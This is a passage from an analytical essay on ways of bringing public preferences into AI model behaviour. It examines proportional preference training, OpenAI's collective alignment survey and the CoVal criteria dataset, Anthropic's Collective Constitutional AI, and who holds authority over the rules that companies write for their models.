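The expected trade-off appeared in the colour task, but even at $\beta=0$ at least one colour got less than a tenth of its proper share. In simulations with rankings generated in the same way and 20 answers, the exact formula guaranteed about a third of the proper share on average, so training a language model to approximate it lost much of the benefit. In the expertise task, the method barely differed from ordinary training. If the minority was the underrepresented group, as the high win rates suggest, its preferred kind of answer appeared about 2.9% of the time, compared with 2.6% under direct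 preference optimization and a proper share of 20%.

The win rates for friendliness are also puzzling, because by the paper's definition no policy should win more than 80% of the time if 20% of people prefer the other style. GPT-4.1 classified the answers in both 80–20 tasks, and the researchers say this added noise. They call their results initial evidence and say measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

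### Which questions suit a random answer?

A proportional model gives different people different answers to the same question, as a maximal lottery does when there is no clear winner. This may even be an advantage when people ask for a holiday idea or a favourite colour. It also suits tasks in which people use many answers together, such as writing examples that reflect the range of opinion in a country.

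The best general argument for it is that small groups keep some influence and small changes in opinion have small effects. If support for an answer moves from 49% to 51%, its probability rises by two percentage points rather than from 0% to 100%. A company would also have less reason to fight over the exact make-up of its rater pool.

However, proportional answers do not necessarily suit more users. If 90% of users want a secular funeral plan and 10% want a religious one, a model that always gives the secular plan suits 90%. A model that gives each plan in proportion suits 82%, because it sometimes gives secular users a religious plan and usually gives religious users a secular one. Asking users which they want would suit nearly everyone.

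On a contested political question, a randomly chosen answer could tell one person that a policy is right and the next that it is wrong, and neither would learn that opinion is divided. Kim and colleagues aim to match the distribution of opinion across many answers. They distinguish this from two aims in earlier research, presenting the range of reasonable views in one answer and adapting to a particular user. A single answer that explains the main positions seems better for someone trying to understand a dispute.

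Random answers are hardest to defend on matters of fact and safety. If 5% of raters believe a dangerous dose of a medicine is correct, a perfectly proportional model would recommend it to about 50,000 of every million people who ask. If 3% of raters approve of giving instructions for a weapon, someone who asks 50 times has a 78% chance of getting them at least once.

Raising $\beta$ reduces such risks. With two answers and $\beta=10$, the model gives the majority's answer 56% of the time when the majority is 51%, 92% when it is 60% and 99.9% when it is 80%. The weapon instructions favoured by 3% would appear about once in 390,000 answers. A developer could therefore use a low $\beta$ for matters of taste and a high one where mistakes are dangerous, but somebody would have to decide which questions belong in each category. A high $\beta$ also makes the model follow the majority when the majority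 is wrong. If 60% of raters believe a medical myth, the model will repeat it almost every time, so the developer needs raters who know the facts.

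## Public ratings inside a company's process: OpenAI's collective alignment survey

In OpenAI's collective alignment survey of August 2025, about 1,000 people ranked answers to contested prompts. Company staff then decided which of the raters' preferences should change the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. The survey therefore did not meet the assumption, made by proportional and strategyproof methods, that raters' judgements will determine how the model behaves.

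OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team after running its Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. In February 2025, it mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed some proposed rules and the behaviour of its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a first attempt to turn such judgements, collected as individual rankings, into changes to the Model Spec.

### From rankings to proposed rules

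The participants lived in 19 countries and were originally from more than 50. They all had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. A sample of the same size that represented humanity would have had about an eighth as many US residents.

OpenAI chose the prompts in advance, focusing on situations where the best behaviour is a matter of opinion. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants saw four answers, three written to reflect different realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o. These contrasting answers, like those in Community Alignment, let people with different values express different preferences. Each person ranked the four answers for 5 to 20 prompts. Each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons,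 so one participant could supply 30 to 120.

The participants did not read the Spec. To compare their preferences with it, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

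An average of 80% can hide strong disagreement on a few subjects. If 90% of the prompts had been about subjects such as honesty, with 85% agreement, and 10% had been about political persuasion, with 35% agreement, the average would still have been 80%. The average also depends on the mix of prompts.

The ranker's judgements may also match people's partly because it had already been trained on human preference data. Where the Spec left room for interpretation, this training may have led it to favour answers people like. OpenAI acknowledges this influence. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help to separate the effect of the training from that of the Spec.

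OpenAI then tried two ways of finding changes to the Spec that would close the largest gaps. In the automated version, a reasoning model proposed new wording based on the disagreements, and the ranker tested whether it brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed points that the automated version missed, for example that people would want the assistant to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But one researcher could not read a much larger sample's responses so closely.

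Both versions require inferring a general rule from judgements about particular answers. Someone who prefers a frank answer about one politician may not want frank answers about all of them. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and says its interpretation may not match what they meant.

### Changes adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, considering participants' preferences alongside safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that rankings of single answers could not reveal. It distinguished clarifications, which fit the Spec's existing principles, from changes of principle. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

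One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, gives the old and new wording. The old version allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new version specifies content for a broad or unspecified audience and adds that the rule applies regardless of topic, politician or party. OpenAI's (2025) October Spec contains the new wording. Under it, the assistant may write a speech on why a candidate is the best choice, but not posts that use the economic anxieties of young British adults to turn them against their government.

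Many participants also wanted the assistant to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said matched its earlier intentions, but it deferred the change until further research and product work could provide safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same two decisions and much the same reasons.

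The reasons are plausible. Someone ranking four replies to one request for a campaign letter isn't prompted to think about a million such letters. OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance on the assistant. But these are also faults in the survey's design. The company could have found out whether participants still wanted the change by describing the risks and asking them again.

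The public did not overrule the company in any of the three examples. The change on political persuasion clarified an existing rule, the proposal on erotica matched a direction OpenAI already favoured, and the proposal on tailored content conflicted with an existing principle and failed. The survey may still have led to a clarification that staff would otherwise have overlooked.

### The criteria behind the rankings

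If most people prefer one answer about basic income, their ranking doesn't show whether they like its evidence, its balance or its length. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published more of the survey participants' responses in *CoVal*, a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria.

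After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The average prompt has about 15 criteria from about 17 people. Participants did not see the criteria that others wrote, so each participant-written criterion has only its author's rating.

The researchers combine the ratings into a score for any answer $y$. In symbols, it is

$$S(y)=\frac{1}{S_{\max}}\sum_k s_k(y)\,\bar r_k\,n_k^{1/4}$$

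where $s_k(y)$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, $\bar r_k$ is the criterion's average rating, $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest total an answer could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows slowly.

Under this rule, one person who writes a criterion and rates it 10 has as much effect as sixteen people who moderately favour another criterion, giving it an average rating of 5. The first criterion contributes $10\times 1^{1/4}=10$, and the second contributes $5\times 16^{1/4}=5\times 2=10$. The table compares this rule with three alternatives.

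| Way of combining ratings | One person's rating of 10 | Sixteen people's average of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 10 | 5 |
| Average × fourth root of raters (CoVal) | 10 | 10 |
| Average × square root of raters | 10 | 20 |
| Sum of all ratings | 10 | 80 |

An average is a sum divided by $n_k$, so the rule multiplies each person's rating by $n_k^{-3/4}$, which is one-eighth for sixteen raters. A rating of 10 therefore adds 1.25 to a shared criterion's contribution, but 10 to that of a new criterion rated only by its author. If the other fifteen people had seen the new criterion and all rated it 0, its contribution would have dropped from 10 to 1.25, so the rule treats their missing ratings almost as if they agreed with the author.

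Criteria written by one person could easily dominate a prompt's score. For example, a prompt might have the six ready-made criteria, each with an average rating of 5 from sixteen people, and nine criteria that individuals wrote and rated 8. The ready-made criteria would contribute 60 in total and the individual ones 72. Writing criteria was optional, so the scoring also favours people who wrote several, much as ordinary training favours prolific raters. Dividing each written criterion's weight by the number its author wrote for that prompt would reduce this advantage.

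Sometimes the extra influence reflects real agreement. For the prompt about basic income, four of the criteria ask in different words for evidence or examples from places that have tried such a policy. If three people each write the same request and rate it 10, they contribute 30, whereas a single shared criterion that all three rated 10 would contribute about 13. Repeating a request therefore works like a vote, but has more influence than rating a criterion already on the list. When eight people rate a shared criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, the average is zero, so the criterion has no effect on the score despite their strong views.

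Hitzig and colleagues describe their rule as a simple prototype and do not claim it is the best. They released the individual ratings partly so that others could try different rules. A written criterion may identify something the ready-made list overlooked. That is a good reason to keep it in the data, but not necessarily to give it as much weight as the judgement of sixteen people.

### The short version and its dominant views

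The researchers also made a shorter version of the dataset, CoVal-core. Language models and human reviewers rewrote the criteria as positive instructions, merged those with the same meaning, and kept up to four highly rated ones that did not conflict. The remaining criteria count equally, so the fourth-root rule does not apply to this version.

This makes the criteria easier to use but removes much of the disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted relevant Islamic context, while another opposed any moral or religious commentary unless the user requested it. The short version has no criterion about religion. Hitzig and colleagues say the short version often reflects the biases of "dominant perspectives" among the participants because it keeps the strongest signals.

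In another prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One of the four criteria kept in the short version requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. A participant with traditional religious beliefs might well object, but an answer can satisfy all four criteria without taking account of that objection. But because the criterion is written out, readers can remove it and see whether a model's score changes, which they cannot do with the hidden reasons behind a ranking.

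### How well the criteria predict people's choices

To test the scores on new judgements, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people for a second study, of whom 685 had taken part in the first and 297 were new participants from 31 countries. The study used 140 of the prompts. For each, people ranked three answers: the crowd's original favourite, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be more helpful and clear.

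When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, with similar results for returning and new participants. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings into one crowd ranking per prompt. The full version of CoVal ordered 75% of answer pairs the same way as the crowd ranking, and the short version 76%.

The scores match the crowd better than they match individuals because averaging hides disagreement. Suppose that on each pair, 70% of people agree with the crowd's order. If the scores follow that order on 75% of pairs and reverse it on the rest, they predict $0.75\times 70\%+0.25\times 30\%$, or 60%, of individual choices. Scores can therefore match the crowd's ranking quite well and still fail to predict what a minority wants.

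The test was also fairly favourable to the scores, because one of the three answers had been rewritten to satisfy the criteria. On the four original answers, the full version matched the crowd's order on 61% of pairs and the short version on 58%, even though the same people had supplied the criteria. The researchers caution against directly comparing these figures with the later ones, because the original answers differed more from one another.

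OpenAI presents CoVal mainly as a diagnostic tool. If OpenAI trained models to maximise the score, they might learn to meet criteria superficially or write longer answers to cover more of them. A high score also means agreement with these participants under this particular rule, not with the public.

### Choosing principles instead of answers

Anthropic had earlier asked the public for principles directly. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a sample of Americans used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. The researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. They then trained a language model to follow these principles using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges and revises answers according to written principles.

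Having participants vote on the principle itself avoids one difficulty in OpenAI's survey, because nobody has to infer the principle from how they ranked four answers. Polis also lets participants reject each other's statements, whereas nobody votes on the criteria that participants write in CoVal. The Polis results were used to train a model, while OpenAI's survey led to changes in a document.

But people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone can support the statement that an AI should be fair, including people who would rank the same four answers about hiring in opposite orders. OpenAI's prompts expose that disagreement. Asking people to vote on principles and then rank answers written under each one would combine the advantages of both methods, though it would take each participant longer.

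Anthropic kept control of Claude after the experiment. *Claude's Constitution*, which currently guides the company's general-access models, sets out the values Anthropic intends them to have. The company describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude and says that people outside the company contributed to it.

### Users, citizens or everyone affected

A company that wants to represent the public has to decide who the public is. Jessica Dai, who co-wrote the comparison of RLHF with an election, ran a workshop on public feedback at UC Berkeley in August 2026. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) considers three groups: a product's users, people recruited for studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report an experience.

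Users know the product, and their conversations record what they ask for in real situations, but usually not why they asked or what happened afterwards. Recruited participants can answer those questions, but in a more artificial setting. Recruitment also introduces distortions, as the PRISM researchers found with an online panel. Dai adds that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states.

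The choice of group can change the result. At the workshop, one speaker showed polls in which Claude users and AI experts were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Suppose 30% of a country's adults use an assistant, and 70% of users but only 40% of non-users approve of some behaviour. Support would be 70% in a perfect sample of users but 49% in a perfect sample of all adults, just short of a majority.

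Anthropic has recently consulted both Claude users and the public. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. At about the same time, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and older. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, Anthropic called this its first survey aimed at the public instead of Claude's users. Both projects are far larger than OpenAI's survey, but their questions were mainly about hopes and fears. The replies do not compare answers to a prompt, so a developer could not train a reward model on them.

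An answer may affect people who are neither users nor fellow citizens. The legal scholar Michele Gilman, quoted in Data & Society's *Democratizing AI*, defines public participation as giving influence to the people a system is most likely to affect. If a letter is written to play on a neighbour's political insecurities, those people include the neighbour. Raters who rank four versions of the letter as if they had requested it leave out the neighbour's point of view, even if their demographics match the census exactly.

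This suggests choosing the population to suit the question. Users have the strongest claim to decide an assistant's tone, because they read its answers. A country's adults have a better claim than users to decide how it discusses their elections. When an answer could harm a third party, the sample should include people likely to be harmed in that way, and participants should hear about the harm before they judge. However, "everyone affected" is hard to turn into a sampling frame, because nobody has a list of the people who will receive messages written with AI. Letting anyone submit reports could help find them, but the reports would not show how common an experience is.

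### Input that a company may refuse

In Coyne's terms, OpenAI's participants supplied evidence but had no authority, because the company had not agreed to be bound by their verdict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped. It also explains that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec and that a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final version, so the public has no vote on it.

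A company has good reasons to keep the power to reject changes that a survey supports. It is responsible for the harm its product causes, and 1,000 people who read English have no mandate from the rest of the world. Hardly anyone would want a survey to authorise instructions for a weapon. Rejecting a change can also protect people outside the sample, as OpenAI's decision on tailored political messages arguably did.

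A company can accept the results it likes, decline the others, and still describe its rules as shaped by the public. OpenAI reduced this risk by publishing its data and the reasons for its main refusals, so outsiders can at least see where it departed from the participants' wishes. It also concedes that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. Only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's poll trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about developing and deploying the technology, so many people may not accept a company's word that a refusal was justified.

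Under OpenAI's hierarchy, public input is most likely to change the lower-ranking rules. Many of these are defaults, such as the assistant's tone, which any user can already change by asking. The rules that users cannot override, including the one on political manipulation, are the hardest for the public to change. Defaults still matter because many people never adjust them, but individuals need public influence less there than on rules they cannot override.

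The October 2026 rewrite of the Spec kept the same division of power. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, while developers and users direct the models within them. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec remains the only source of top-level instructions. Even an adopted rule takes time to affect the models, since CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

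Anthropic has promised a different kind of accountability. In July 2026 it invited the public to submit hard questions about AI. In a statement published by Creative Salon as *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions*, it said it would report what it does about them and where it falls short. Such reporting makes inaction more visible, but the company still decides what to do.

A developer could go further and still keep some safeguards. Before a survey, it could name the questions on which it will follow the result, the population it will sample and the majority it will require. It could reserve a veto for specified dangers and let an outside body check each use of that veto. Participants would then have authority over a limited set of questions, and the company could not choose which results to follow after seeing them.

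In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving companies less control over the decision. A randomly selected council of 100 Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gather enough signatures. Companies could refuse to train their models on one of the three, but they would then be ineligible for federal contracts.

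The council would choose among complete documents rather than draft its own. If it liked one constitution's rules on privacy and another's on political speech, it could adopt both only by accepting the rest of each document. The people who wrote the submissions would keep much of the influence, as the writers of candidate answers do in a survey. Later councils could amend the chosen constitutions, but a council of Americans would still be shaping models that people use in many other countries.
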